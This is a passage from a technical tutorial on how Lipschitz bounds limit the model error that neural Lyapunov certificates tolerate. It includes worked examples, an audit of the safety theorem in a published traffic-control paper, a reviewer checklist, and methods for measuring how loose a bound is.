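Suppose V is a network that behaves like |x| but has a layer-product bound of 4. The proof must then allow for model error raising V by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so the ball grows to 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0 m/s. To prove the original ball of 0.25 m/s with this bound, the designer would need a model accurate to 0.0125 m/s. Overestimating L by some factor divides the tolerated model error by the same factor, even though the car, controller and model are unchanged.

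The shape of V can cause the same kind of loss. On speeds within 3 m/s of the set speed, V = x² has a Lipschitz constant of 6, and it falls by 0.36x² per step. With e = 0.05 the proof needs 0.36x² > 0.3, so it gives a ball of radius 0.91. The constant 6 applies only at the edge of the region, while the proof is tightest near the centre, where V is nearly flat. Using the slope of V at each state avoids this loss. Wei and colleagues do so in continuous time, where they require

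∇V(x) · f̂(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)ᵀG‖ · ε(x) < 0.

Here f̂ gives the rate of change of the state, ∇V is the gradient of V, ε(x) is a known bound on the disturbance at state x, and the matrix G determines which parts of the state the disturbance can affect.

Wei and colleagues require this decrease only outside a ball of radius μ. The state may end up in a larger ball, because the level sets of V are usually not round. Suppose V lies between ‖x‖ and 2‖x‖ and μ = 0.25. Then V can be as high as 0.5 on the ball, and the level set V ≤ 0.5 may extend to a distance of 0.5, so the guarantee is for that larger radius. In discrete time, a designer also has to check how far one step can carry the state out of the ball.

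The limit ε(x) can depend on the state, which matters for errors that shrink near the equilibrium. If the car's model error is at most 0.1|x| instead of a constant, the next deviation is at most 0.9|x| and the car converges to its set speed. It also converges for any other proportional error below 0.2|x|. The doubled mass in the earlier example causes an error of this kind.

### Sensor errors use up the same tolerance

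The controller's Lipschitz constant affects the threshold once the measurements are imperfect. A sensor error of size n changes the action by up to L_π n, where L_π is the controller's constant. If the model's next state changes by at most J_u times a change in the action, the combined error per step is at most

e + J_u L_π n,

and this sum has to stay below m/L. With a speedometer error of 0.5 m/s, the second term is 0.78 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.078 m/s, which is more than the assumed model error of 0.05. Together they enlarge the proven ball from 0.25 to 0.64 m/s. A certificate that gives the whole threshold to model error leaves nothing for the sensors.

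### Checking a grid of states

The derivation assumes that V falls by m at every state, but a computer can evaluate V only at finitely many. Suppose the designer checks a grid and every state in the region lies within a distance t of a grid point. Let J be the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop model F̂. Between a state and its nearest grid point, V(x) can change by Lt and V(F̂(x)) by LJt. A decrease of m at every grid point therefore guarantees a decrease of m − L(1 + J)t everywhere, and the condition becomes

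e < m/L − (1 + J)t.

A grid that is too coarse makes the right-hand side negative, and the check then proves nothing, even for a perfect model.

The closed-loop constant depends on both networks. By the chain rule,

J ≤ J_x + J_u L_π,

where J_x and J_u bound the model's Jacobian with respect to the state and the action. For the car this gives 0.96 + 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 1.12, although the true closed-loop constant is 0.8. The bound is higher because it ignores the sign of the controller's slope, as the small-gain argument did. For deviations of at least 1 m/s, where m = 0.2, the condition is e < 0.2 − 2.12t. Grid points 0.1 m/s apart give t = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.094.

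A finer grid can compensate for a loose bound on the controller, but not for an overestimate of V's Lipschitz constant. If the layer product certifies the cruise controller only at L_π = 1, the factor 2.12 rises to 2.74, and the grid must be 1.3 times finer to compensate. The number of grid points rises steeply with the number of states. To keep the grid term to at most half of the 0.2, the car needs about 210 points for deviations of up to 10 m/s either way. A system with four states, the same constants and the same range in each state would need about 32 billion.

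The correction appears in Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their dynamics model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the mean everywhere, so βσ takes the place of e. At every grid point they require

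V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − L_V(1 + L_f(1 + L_π))t.

Dividing by L_V gives the condition above, with J = L_f(1 + L_π). The derivation defines distance as the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates. It uses a single constant L_f, which must be known in advance, for the true plant's response to both state and action.

The advantage of this form is that the error limit varies from state to state and shrinks as data come in. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. The algorithm collected data only where the current certificate held, then retrained the controller and recomputed the certified region. After 50 data points, that region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction.

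The experiment used β = 2 because the theoretical value was so conservative that it slowed learning. With this choice, the error limit holds with high probability only at each state individually, whereas a stability proof needs it to hold at all states simultaneously. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the method than for that particular certificate.

### Predictions over several steps

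A one-step proof evaluates V at the plant's actual state, so earlier model errors do not build up in it. They do build up when someone simulates the model for many steps and concludes that the plant will behave in the same way. As in model predictive control, the error after k steps is at most e(1 + J + ⋯ + Jᵏ⁻¹), which for J ≠ 1 equals

e(Jᵏ − 1)/(J − 1).

For J = 1.2 and k = 10 this is about 26e, and for k = 50 it is about 45,000e. If J is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − J), which is 5e for J = 0.8. The same factor of 5 gave the ball of radius 0.25 for an error of 0.05.

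If a simulated vehicle stays at least 0.5 m away from an obstacle for ten steps, the real vehicle is safe when e is below 0.5/26 ≈ 0.019 m. If the designer can only prove J ≤ 1.4 instead of J ≤ 1.2, the factor of 26 becomes 70 and the threshold falls to 0.007 m. Overestimating J by 17 per cent therefore reduces the tolerance by almost two thirds, and by more over a larger number of steps.

Sometimes V falls only over several steps. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) can double the length of the state in one step, but five steps always shorten it by at least 37 per cent. With V = ‖x‖, a proof over five steps has to allow for an error of 37e, so for states of length 1 or more the threshold is about 0.37/37 = 0.01. Weighting the second coordinate more heavily gives a higher threshold. The function V = √(x₁² + 16x₂²) falls by at least 19 per cent at every step and has L = 4, so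 the threshold is 0.19/4 ≈ 0.048. It is usually worth looking for a V that falls at every step before trying longer predictions.

### Training for a larger threshold

If the threshold is m/L, training can raise it by making V fall faster or by making V flatter. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) tried this in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, on tasks where a system must reach a goal set without entering an unsafe set. Their certificate V is at most 1 on the starting states, is above 1 on the unsafe set, and falls by at least m at every step until the system reaches the goal set. Since V never rises before then, the system cannot enter the unsafe set on the way, and since V has a lower limit, the system must eventually reach the goal set. Excluding the goal set from the decrease condition avoids the vanishing decrease near the equilibrium, but the guarantee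 ends once the system reaches the goal set.

They compared three additions to the training loss:

1. A penalty applies when the product of V's spectral norms exceeds a target τ.
2. The loss requires V to fall by an extra Lδ at each training state, where δ is the error to tolerate.
3. An adversarial search looks for the worst next state within δ of the predicted one, and the loss requires V to fall there too.

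The penalty acts on the product of the norms, so it avoids the objection that Gouk and colleagues raised against penalising the sum of their squares. After each round of training, a program called Marabou searched the whole region for violations without using a grid, and training continued on any it found.

The table gives the largest error per step that each finished certificate tolerates, for an inverted pendulum and for a 12 kg spacecraft docking with another. These thresholds were computed with Marabou, and the error is measured by its largest component.

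| Addition to the loss | Pendulum, main run | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, main run | Docking, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Penalty on norm product | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Extra decrease of Lδ | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Adversarial search | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

The abstract claims an improvement of up to 4.6 times. This figure comes from the pendulum's main run, where the threshold rose by 460 per cent, which is a ratio of 5.6. The ordinary certificate was unusually bad in that run. Over five runs, the penalty raised the pendulum's threshold by a factor of 1.7, and the adversarial search, which doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, did slightly better. For docking, the penalty was the best method, with a factor of 1.9.

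The formula m/L greatly understates these thresholds. The pendulum certificate was trained with m = 0.005 and τ = 3. Converting τ to the largest-component norm multiplies it by √2, so the formula gives a guaranteed threshold of only 0.005/4.24 ≈ 0.0012, a seventh of what Marabou verified in the main run. For docking, with m = 0.01, τ = 1 and four states, it gives 0.005, less than a third of the verified value. The formula combines the smallest decrease with the steepest slope, which rarely occur at the same point, and the norm product also overestimates the slope. In a separate docking test, lowering τ from 3 to 1 raised the verified threshold only from 0.013 to 0.015, whereas by the formula it should have tripled. With τ = 0.8, training did not finish within 12 hours.

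The formula also does not quite apply to these certificates, because Wang and colleagues overwrite the network's output with 1.2 on the unsafe set and −10 on the goal set, which makes V jump at both borders. A small error that carries the next state across a border can change V by much more than L times the error, so Marabou's direct check is the better evidence.

How strict these thresholds are depends on the physical units. In the paper's equations, full motor torque changes the pendulum's angular velocity by 8 rad/s in one step of 0.05 s, so an error of 0.0084 rad/s corresponds to about 0.1 per cent of full torque. Gravity adds about 0.22 rad/s per step at a tilt of 0.3 rad, so misjudging its effect by 4 per cent would use up the whole tolerance. For the spacecraft, an error of 0.0172 m/s in one step of 1 s corresponds to an unmodelled force of 0.2 N, a fifth of full thrust. The docking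 certificate might well hold on real hardware, but the pendulum certificate probably would not.

Tolerating the largest possible error also leaves almost no guaranteed progress per step. At the reported thresholds, the Marabou check required V to fall by only 10⁻⁶ per step. If V has to fall from 1 to 0 before the pendulum reaches the goal, the proof allows a million steps, or about 14 hours. A certificate that must also guarantee an arrival time has to reserve part of m for progress.

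In simulations, the docking controllers trained with either Lipschitz method succeeded in every run under adversarial errors of 0.03, nearly twice the certified threshold, while the ordinary controller succeeded in 41 per cent. Under random errors of 0.05, however, every controller succeeded in every run, so random testing alone would not have shown a difference between them.

### Interconnected systems with learned dynamics

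Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, apply the threshold to groups of vehicles, drones and power inverters. In a line of cars, a small speed change at the front can grow from car to car until the traffic stops. String stability means that such disturbances do not grow along the chain, however long it is. Each agent i has its own Lyapunov function V_i, and the proof requires

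V_i(next state) ≤ Σ γ_ij V_j + ψ‖d_i‖,

where the sum covers the agent and its neighbours, d_i is the outside disturbance and ψ is a fixed number. The coefficients γ_ij for each agent must add up to at most 1 − η for some positive η. This is a small-gain condition for networks.

Zhou and colleagues verify the inequality on a learned dynamics model, with an extra margin δ_i subtracted from the right-hand side. The margin must be at least L_V times the model error, as in the single-step derivation. They also derive the error limit itself, instead of assuming it. If ê is the largest error on a grid with spacings Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the error anywhere in the region is at most

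e = ê + ½(L_f + L_f̂)(1 + L_π)‖Δ‖,

where L_f and L_f̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model. The argument is the one that could have supported the error limit for Neural Lander, and it has the same weakness. Normalisation can provide L_f̂ and L_π, but Zhou and colleagues have to assume that L_f is known from physics.

The grid term can easily make up most of the error limit. With all three Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and four coordinates in steps of 0.1, a measured error of 0.01 becomes a limit of 0.41. A drone that follows another has six states of its own and six from its neighbour. Arranged as a grid in those 12 dimensions, the 30,000 samples that Zhou and colleagues start training with would give fewer than three values per coordinate. They report no values for δ_i, ê or the Lipschitz constants, so a reader cannot tell how much model error their certificates tolerate.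 In simulations in *Neural Barriers* (2026), a controller that relies on an error limit of this kind stayed safe as the Lipschitz constant of the unmodelled dynamics rose from 0.1 to 0.4, but it became more and more conservative.

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues also has a flaw that comes from the vanishing decrease. It requires the margin δ_i at every state in the operating region, including the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, without a disturbance, every term on the right-hand side is zero except −δ_i, so V_i would have to become negative. The theorem's other condition rules that out, so no function can satisfy the inequality as printed. The verifier did accept certificates, so the check must have treated states near the equilibrium differently, but the theorem does not allow for that.

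The repair is to drop the margin and count the model error as a disturbance. If V is the largest of the V_i and d the largest disturbance, repeating the inequality for k steps gives

V after k steps ≤ (1 − η)ᵏ · V at the start + (ψd + L_V e)/η.

The limit still does not depend on the number of agents, so disturbances cannot grow with the length of the chain. But each agent may now keep a small deviation even after the disturbance vanishes. With η = 0.2, L_V = 1 and e = 0.05, this deviation again stays within a ball of radius 0.25.

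In the simulated platoon, the retrained controllers kept disturbances from growing. When the lead vehicle's speed oscillated by 7 m/s every 15 seconds, the original controller amplified the oscillation by up to 4.6 times from one vehicle to the next. An earlier certificate method reduced this factor to 1.12, and the new method reduced it to 0.993. Training and verification for 50 vehicles took about 18 minutes, because vehicles with identical dynamics and connections can share one certificate. When every vehicle was treated separately, the run exceeded the four-hour limit.

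Real vehicles differ from one another, and for such variation Zhou and colleagues prove a result that needs no limit on the size of the error. Suppose the next state depends linearly on the unknown parameters and V is convex. If V passes the check at the extreme parameter values, it passes for every combination in between. In a simplified model of the cruise controller, a car of M times the empty mass obeys x⁺ = (1 − 0.2/M)x, which is linear in 1/M. V = |x| falls for M = 1 and for M = 2, so it falls for every total mass from the empty mass to twice that. When the designer knows which parameters are uncertain, this result tolerates far larger errors than m/L, which must cover an error in the worst direction at every step.

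## Comparing measured error with the threshold in a published controller

Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) report both a measured model error and the threshold it must meet in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*. The drone papers and the platoon paper don't give the numbers needed for this comparison. Chandra, Navneet and colleagues' system, STREAM-RL, controls the traffic signals at 16 simulated intersections in a 4 × 4 grid. They measure a model error of 0.074, calculate that their proof allows an error of up to 0.089, and conclude that their safety theorem applies.

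Chandra and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 4 February 2026. Its first page has the footer of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, but also the note "Preliminary work. Under review". The preprint's listing names no venue.

### The threshold and its inputs

The state s contains queues, waiting times and throughput at the intersections, traffic forecasts and their uncertainty, anomaly indicators and the time. A learned dynamics model, the average of five networks, predicts the next state ŝ′. The controller should keep the average queue below 50 vehicles, the longest wait below 120 seconds and throughput at or above 80 per cent of a baseline. The violation d(s) is the sum of the amounts by which a state misses these limits.

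The Lyapunov function, which the paper calls L_ψ, is

V(s) = ‖g(s)‖² + η‖s − s_safe‖²_Q.

Here g is a spectrally normalised network, s_safe is an uncongested state, η is a weight, and the learned matrix Q determines how much each part of the state counts. An action passes the safety check if the model predicts

V(ŝ′) − V(s) ≤ −κd(s) + δ.

The theorem then requires the model error to stay below

ε* = (δ + κd̄) / (L_V(1 + J)).

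The symbols are:

- ε*, the model-error threshold, as a fraction of the length of the next state;
- δ, the slack, by which V may rise in one step when there is no violation;
- κ, the decrease in V required per unit of violation;
- d̄, the average violation under the trained controller;
- L_V, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of V, reported as 2.41;
- J, an upper bound on the spectral norm of the dynamics model's Jacobian, reported as 1.23.

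The denominator is 2.41 × 2.23 ≈ 5.37, so a threshold of 0.089 implies a numerator of about 0.478. The paper gives no values for δ, κ or d̄, so a reader cannot recompute the threshold.

Over ten training runs, 95.2% of episodes had no violation, compared with 69% for ordinary proximal policy optimisation and 86% for LAMBDA, an earlier safe-learning method. V fell in 92.3% of steps. Chandra and colleagues in several places call their Lipschitz bounds certified, but also state that they are "not formal verification-level certification" and describe them as practical bounds that the training procedure enforces.

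### A margin of 20 per cent

The threshold is 1.20 times the measured error. If the true value of L_V(1 + J) were about 20 per cent larger (6.46 instead of 5.37), there would be no margin between the two.

Chandra and colleagues report an error of 0.074 ± 0.008, and at the upper end, 0.082, the margin below the threshold is less than 9 per cent. They apply a floor of 0.1 to the length of the next state before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. The proof has no such floor, and without it they measure an error of 0.082. If that figure has the same uncertainty, its range extends to 0.090, just above the threshold.

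### Auditing the proof

Like the single-step derivation, the proof assumes that a prediction error changes V by at most L_V times its size. But V is quadratic, so it gets steeper with distance from s_safe. On a ball of radius R around s_safe, a valid bound is

2G + 2ησ(Q)R,

where G is the greatest length of g(s) in the ball and g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The paper's formula has 2ησ(Q) without the R, which is enough only for R ≤ 1, and the paper specifies no region. If the quadratic term contributes 1.0 of the reported 2.41, a radius of 1.5 raises the bound to at least 2.91, and that alone erases the margin.

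The next step converts the relative error into an absolute one, assuming that the length of the next state is at most (1 + J_plant)‖s‖, where J_plant is the norm of the plant's Jacobian. A Lipschitz bound does not imply this inequality. If the state consisted only of queues, an empty network would have ‖s‖ = 0, and the inequality would rule out any new arrivals.

The plant's Jacobian is unknown, so Chandra and colleagues use the model's instead. Normalisation can make the model's response flatter than the plant's, so this substitution may well underestimate the slope. In real traffic, a few extra cars can fill a road and block the intersection behind it, and a flat model misses this kind of steep response.

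The Jacobian isn't actually needed here. If every prediction has a relative error of at most ε < 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖s′ − ŝ′‖ ≤ ε/(1 − ε) · ‖ŝ′‖,

and the controller can calculate the right-hand side from its own prediction. For ε = 0.074 the factor is 0.080.

The reported J = 1.23 is also odd. Chandra and colleagues cap every layer's spectral norm at 1, so with activations such as ReLU the product of the norms should be at most 1, and averaging five networks cannot raise it. Something else must add gain, perhaps a connection that adds the current state to the output, a scaling step, or underestimated norms. The value may still be a valid bound, but readers need to know where it comes from.

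A more serious problem is that the measured error is an average, while the proof applies it to individual predictions. If 99 per cent of predictions had a relative error of 0.05 and the rest had one of 2.45, the average would be 0.074. Yet at the paper's 15-minute control interval, the model would be wrong by more than twice the length of the state about once a day. With an average of 0.074, up to 83 per cent of predictions could have errors above 0.089.

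The average relative error can mislead even for a claim about averages if relative errors are larger in heavy traffic. For example, if two kinds of state are equally common, one with length 0.5 and relative error 0.02 and the other with length 1.5 and relative error 0.128, the average relative error is again 0.074 and the average length is 1. But the average absolute error is 0.101, which is larger than the 0.074 obtained by multiplying those two averages.

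Including easily predicted signals in the state also lowers the relative error. If the vector of queues has length 1 and the model's prediction is off by 0.1, the relative error is 10 per cent. Adding a vector of clock signals with length √2, which the model predicts perfectly, reduces it to 5.8 per cent, although the traffic prediction is no better.

The appendix then derives a threshold with the average length of the state in the denominator. The formula in the main text omits this length, which is harmless only if the length is at most 1. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.2 lowers the measured error from 0.082 to 0.068, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, which suggests that the average length is close to 1. A worst-case proof would need the maximum length instead of the average, and the maximum is probably larger.

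The slack enters the threshold with the wrong sign. If e is the absolute prediction error, the safety check guarantees only that the true change in V is at most

−κd(s) + δ + L_V e.

For V to fall, L_V e must be less than κd(s) − δ. The published formula instead sets the limit at κd̄ + δ, where d̄ is the average violation. At that limit, V could rise by as much as 2δ in a step whose violation equals the average.

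The formula should not include the average violation, d̄, either. The more a controller violates its limits, the higher d̄ and the threshold are, so more model error passes. For a controller with no violations, the corrected numerator is −δ, so no error passes. Chandra and colleagues note that d̄ depends on the controller, so they start with d̄ = 1, measure it after training and recompute the threshold. If the comparison fails, they retrain with tighter constraints, which should lower d̄ and make the comparison harder to pass. Their table for different floors lists safety rates from 94.1% to 95.4%, but the threshold is 0.089 in every row, so they may not have recomputed it each time.

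The table shows how much each quantity must change to reduce the margin to zero if the others stay the same. For the slack, the published numerator stays at 0.478 and only the sign changes.

| Quantity | Value in the paper | Value that erases the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the slope of V | 2.41 | 2.90 |
| Jacobian bound | 1.23 | 1.68 |
| Average length of the state | omitted, equivalent to 1 | 1.20 |
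| Slack, with the sign corrected | not reported | 0.04 |

According to the theorem, the expected violation eventually falls to δ/κ or less. This does not follow even if the error is below the threshold, because V can decrease on average over all violating states without decreasing at each of them. Near the limits, κd(s) is almost zero, so any fixed model error exceeds it, as also happens near an equilibrium.

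### A weaker claim that an average error supports

An average error can still support a claim about average violation. If every action passes the safety check, adding up the changes in V over T steps gives

average of d(s) ≤ (δ + L_V ē)/κ + V(s₀)/(κT),

where ē is the average absolute prediction error along the run and s₀ is the starting state. The last term vanishes as the run gets longer. This result has no threshold, because a worse model simply allows more violation. With invented values of δ = 0.05, κ = 0.5 and ē = 0.07, and with L_V = 2.41, the limit is 0.44, more than four times the δ/κ = 0.1 that the theorem promises.

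The claim holds only if L_V is valid for the states that occur, the errors come from runs of the final controller, and every action passes the check. The published algorithm does not ensure the last condition, because it adjusts a failing action for a fixed number of steps and then uses it without checking again. Recording by how much each final action fails, and adding the average to δ, would account for these failures.

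The reported comparison can serve as a warning. A measured error of 0.5 against a threshold of 0.089 would be a clear reason to distrust the model, and a rise from 0.074 to 0.12 during operation would suggest that traffic patterns had changed. The share of steps in which V falls is also useful, but it doesn't show how large the rises are. If V falls in 92.3% of steps but ends a long run about where it started, the average rise is about twelve times the average fall.

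The better evidence for STREAM-RL comes from removing or weakening its safety check. Without the check, 71.4% of episodes had no violation. Adding the Lyapunov condition as a weak penalty raised this to 85.3%, a stronger penalty to 91.2%, and the full check to 95.2%. The average reward fell from 16.2 to 15.1. These results suggest that the learned V helps in this simulation, whether or not the theorem is correct.

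### Bounding the worst-case error

A sound comparison requires a fixed region of states and actions, and an error bound that holds everywhere in that region, including between the data points. A relative bound is acceptable if it holds at each state, like the state-dependent disturbance limit that Wei and colleagues use.

Known physics sometimes provides such a bound directly. Only so many vehicles can leave a lane during a green light, and only so many can arrive from the roads leading to the intersection, so the next queue must lie in a known range. These limits are often crude, but they also hold where there are no data.

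Otherwise the bound has to be extended from samples with Lipschitz constants, as in the platoon paper. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, do this in continuous time. They require V to fall at a rate of more than β on the model, outside a small ball around the equilibrium, and the plant is then stable if

(K_f + K_φ)r + α < β/M.

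Here K_f and K_φ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model, r is the greatest distance from any point to its nearest sample, α is the largest error at a sample, and M bounds the gradient of V. A solver searches the whole region for violations of the Lyapunov conditions. Inside the small ball, where the decrease vanishes, the proof relies on a known linear model of the plant.

The reported values for a wheeled robot following a path are K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, r = 0.0001, α = 0.007, M = 4.43 and β = 0.1. The left side is 0.0223 and the right side is 0.0226. This margin of about 1 per cent is much smaller than STREAM-RL's, but it would be enough because both sides are meant to cover the worst case.

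Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues calculate K_f from the robot's equations, even though their method treats those equations as unknown. The sample spacing is so small that covering two states in the stated region and one input between −5 and 5 would take at least 5 trillion samples. If r were 0.001, the left side would be 0.16, seven times too large for the proof to hold.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses the Lipschitz constant of the residual error directly. This constant can be far smaller than K_f + K_φ, because the slopes of an accurate model largely cancel those of the plant. In the paper's introductory example, the constant is 0.1919, every point in the region is within 0.3633 of a sample, and the largest error at a sample is 0.1161. The error is therefore at most 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186 everywhere in the region.

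The paper estimates the residual's Lipschitz constant from data. The steepest slope among many random pairs of samples underestimates this constant, so the paper repeats the draw many times, fits a distribution with an upper limit to the steepest slopes, and adds a safety allowance to that limit. It chooses the allowance so that the estimate is at least as high as the true constant with a probability of 97.5 per cent. The full guarantee needs three such constants, so its probability is 0.975³, or about 93 per cent.

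This probability is exact only as the number of pairs in each draw approaches infinity. A statistical test checks whether the distribution fits, but passing it doesn't prove that the estimate is high enough. The method also assumes a plant without randomness. If the same state and action can lead to two different next states, the slope between them is infinite, so the method would not work directly on traffic with random arrivals.

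### Errors at the states the controller visits

A controller that uses a model to choose actions tends to choose those whose results the model predicts too favourably. Suppose ten actions all leave V unchanged, but the model's predictions of the change have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The action that looks best will have a predicted change of about −0.15 on average. The same problem arises whenever STREAM-RL adjusts an action to lower the predicted V, so errors on held-out data may understate the errors for the actions it chooses.

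The paper's pseudocode compares the measured model error with the threshold before initialising the controller and V. The later verification loop measures the average violation again under the trained controller, but it does not remeasure the model error.

Knuth and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting where the controller can go. Their trusted region is the union of balls around training samples, and the planner accepts a step only if the predicted state and action lie far enough inside this region that an error within the bound cannot take the system out of it. They also check that some correction would return the model to the plan in one step, which requires at least as many controls as states.

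For a simulated six-state drone, the error bound was 0.134, and in 100 runs the drone never strayed more than about 0.01 from its plan. A planner without these restrictions strayed by 10.6 on average and by 153 in the worst run, even though the researchers gave it a choice of two models and counted the better result. In a two-dimensional example, the bound was 0.215 and the largest deviation was 0.199, so the bound was not especially loose.

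A Lyapunov proof can do the same with a level set of V that the plant cannot leave. If no such set is available, the remaining option is to test the final controller on fresh episodes. If 300 independent episodes contain no error above some limit, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 1 per cent of all such episodes contain one. This bound applies only to traffic like that in the test, and the 300 episodes must come after the last change to the controller.

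### Checklist for the comparison

Anyone presenting or reviewing such a comparison should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which states and actions does the region contain, and what keeps the closed loop inside it?
2. Do the error and the threshold use the same norm, units and state components, and are both absolute or both relative?
3. Does the error bound cover every point in the region, or only an average or the sampled points?
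4. Do the Lipschitz constants hold on the whole region, and do they include scalings and connections outside the normalised layers?
5. Which constants describe the plant, and where do they come from?
6. Does the threshold follow from the decrease condition with the correct signs, and does the paper give every value in it?
7. Did the error data come from the final controller, or does the proof cover the change in states?
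8. Is the upper end of the error still below the lower end of the threshold?

For the cruise controller, consider deviations of up to 10 m/s from the set speed. With V = |x|, the threshold is 0.2 m/s per step for all deviations of at least 1 m/s. Suppose test drives on a flat road take measurements at speeds 0.5 m/s apart, and the load never exceeds twice the empty mass. This load limit keeps the slope of the residual to at most about 0.1.

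| Source of error | Bound per step (m/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error at a sampled speed | 0.030 | Test drives |
| Change between samples | 0.025 | Residual slope of 0.1, distance of at most 0.25 m/s |
| Road slope of up to 1 per cent | 0.039 | Gravity |
| Speedometer error of up to 0.5 m/s | 0.078 | The controller's Lipschitz constant |
| Total | 0.172 | |

If the test drives are accurate to 0.01 m/s, the total is at most 0.182, which leaves a margin of 9 per cent. The car then returns to within 1 m/s of its set speed and stays there. On a 2 per cent slope the total would be about 0.22, so the certificate must include the 1 per cent slope limit.

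## Measuring how loose the bound is

The tightness ratio is a certified upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant divided by the true constant. A controller with a certified bound of 10 and a true constant of 2 has a ratio of 5, so its steepest slope is at most a fifth of what its stability proof allows. Without an estimate of the ratio, a designer can't tell whether a certificate failed because the controller is dangerous or because the bound is loose. If the bound is on the Lipschitz constant of a Lyapunov function, looseness also divides the tolerated model error by the tightness ratio.

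### Bracketing the true constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the practical approach is to search for a lower bound ℓ and prove an upper bound U. The true constant lies between them, so the tightness ratio of U is at most U/ℓ. If the layer product is P and a better method proves a smaller upper bound B, then P is too large by a factor of between P/B and P/ℓ.

The spectral norm of the controller's Jacobian at any single state is a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Automatic differentiation gives the Jacobian, and power iteration estimates its norm. Power iteration tends to underestimate the norm, but an underestimate is still a valid lower bound.

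Random sampling is a reasonable start, but it can miss a small steep patch, so a gradient search should follow. With a smooth activation such as tanh, the search starts at the steepest sample and computes the top singular vectors u and v of the Jacobian J(x). It then moves x in the direction that increases uᵀJ(x)v fastest, recomputes u and v, and repeats, keeping x inside the certified region.

With ReLU this search gets stuck, because the Jacobian is constant on each patch of inputs, which leaves no gradient to follow. It works better to search for a pair of inputs x and y that maximises ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖. Every pair in the region gives a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the search can move across the borders between patches.

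### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose the first layer is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.05) and the second is diag(0.05, 1). Each has spectral norm 1, so the layer-product bound is 1. The first layer shrinks the second coordinate by a factor of 20, and the second layer does the same to the first coordinate. Together they multiply every vector by 0.05, so the tightness ratio is 20. Repeating the pair gives four layers with a product bound of 1, a true norm of 0.0025 and a ratio of 400.

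The product of two matrices' spectral norms equals the norm of their product only if the first matrix maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second stretches most. Adjacent layers rarely align this way. The gap depends on how unequal the singular values are. A matrix that stretches every direction equally adds no gap, but when a single direction dominates, the true norm can be a tiny fraction of the bound.

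### Activations that switch off or flatten

The layer product also assumes that every neuron is at its steepest at the same time, which is often impossible. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The bound allows for both neurons being active at once, but they never are. A tanh neuron whose input never falls below 2 has a slope of at most 0.071, but its slope is taken as 1 in the layer product.

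The norm of the product of all the weight matrices accounts for misalignment, but it is not a valid bound because it can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. In the small network from the first section, ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂), the product has norm √26 ≈ 5.10, but the true constant is √41 ≈ 6.40. When both neurons are active, their outputs partly cancel, and switching off the first removes the cancellation.

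### Normalisation does not tighten the bound

Multiplying each weight matrix of a trained ReLU network by a positive number, and scaling the biases to match, multiplies the output, the true Lipschitz constant and the layer-product bound by the product of these numbers. The ratio of the bound to the true constant therefore stays the same. Spectral normalisation of a given set of weights is a rescaling of this kind, so it makes the bound small but no tighter. The two diagonal matrices above already have norm 1, so normalising them changes nothing. With tanh, smaller weights move the neurons towards the steep middle of their range, which can change the ratio, but the matrices remain misaligned.

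This matters most for unstable plants. Stabilising x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u needs a controller with a true Lipschitz constant of more than 2. If the network's layer product is 20 times its true constant, the product has to exceed 40, so a controller with its product capped at 10 could not stabilise the plant.

Training under a cap could narrow the gap. If the task needs a slope close to the cap, training favours weights whose stretched directions line up across layers, since that is the only way left to make the network steeper. If the task needs much less slope, training does not favour alignment. Constant normalisation then keeps the product at the cap, whereas clipping allows it to fall. Under constant normalisation, the product stays at the cap even if the network has learned to output a constant, which makes the ratio infinite.

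There is little evidence on whether trained networks with a cap get close to their bound, and it does not look encouraging. In the sine wave experiment of Gouk and colleagues, the capped networks stayed below their bound even though the loss pushed them towards it. Those were small networks on a toy task, and most published measurements of tightness use untrained, random weights. It is therefore best to measure the ratio on the exported controller.

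### SeqLip

SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman proposed in 2018, accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers. For three weight matrices, the Jacobian is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ and D₂ hold the activation slopes. SeqLip uses the singular value decomposition W₂ = UΣVᵀ and splits Σ into two equal factors √Σ, which gives

σ(J) ≤ max σ(W₃D₂U√Σ) · max σ(√ΣVᵀD₁W₁).

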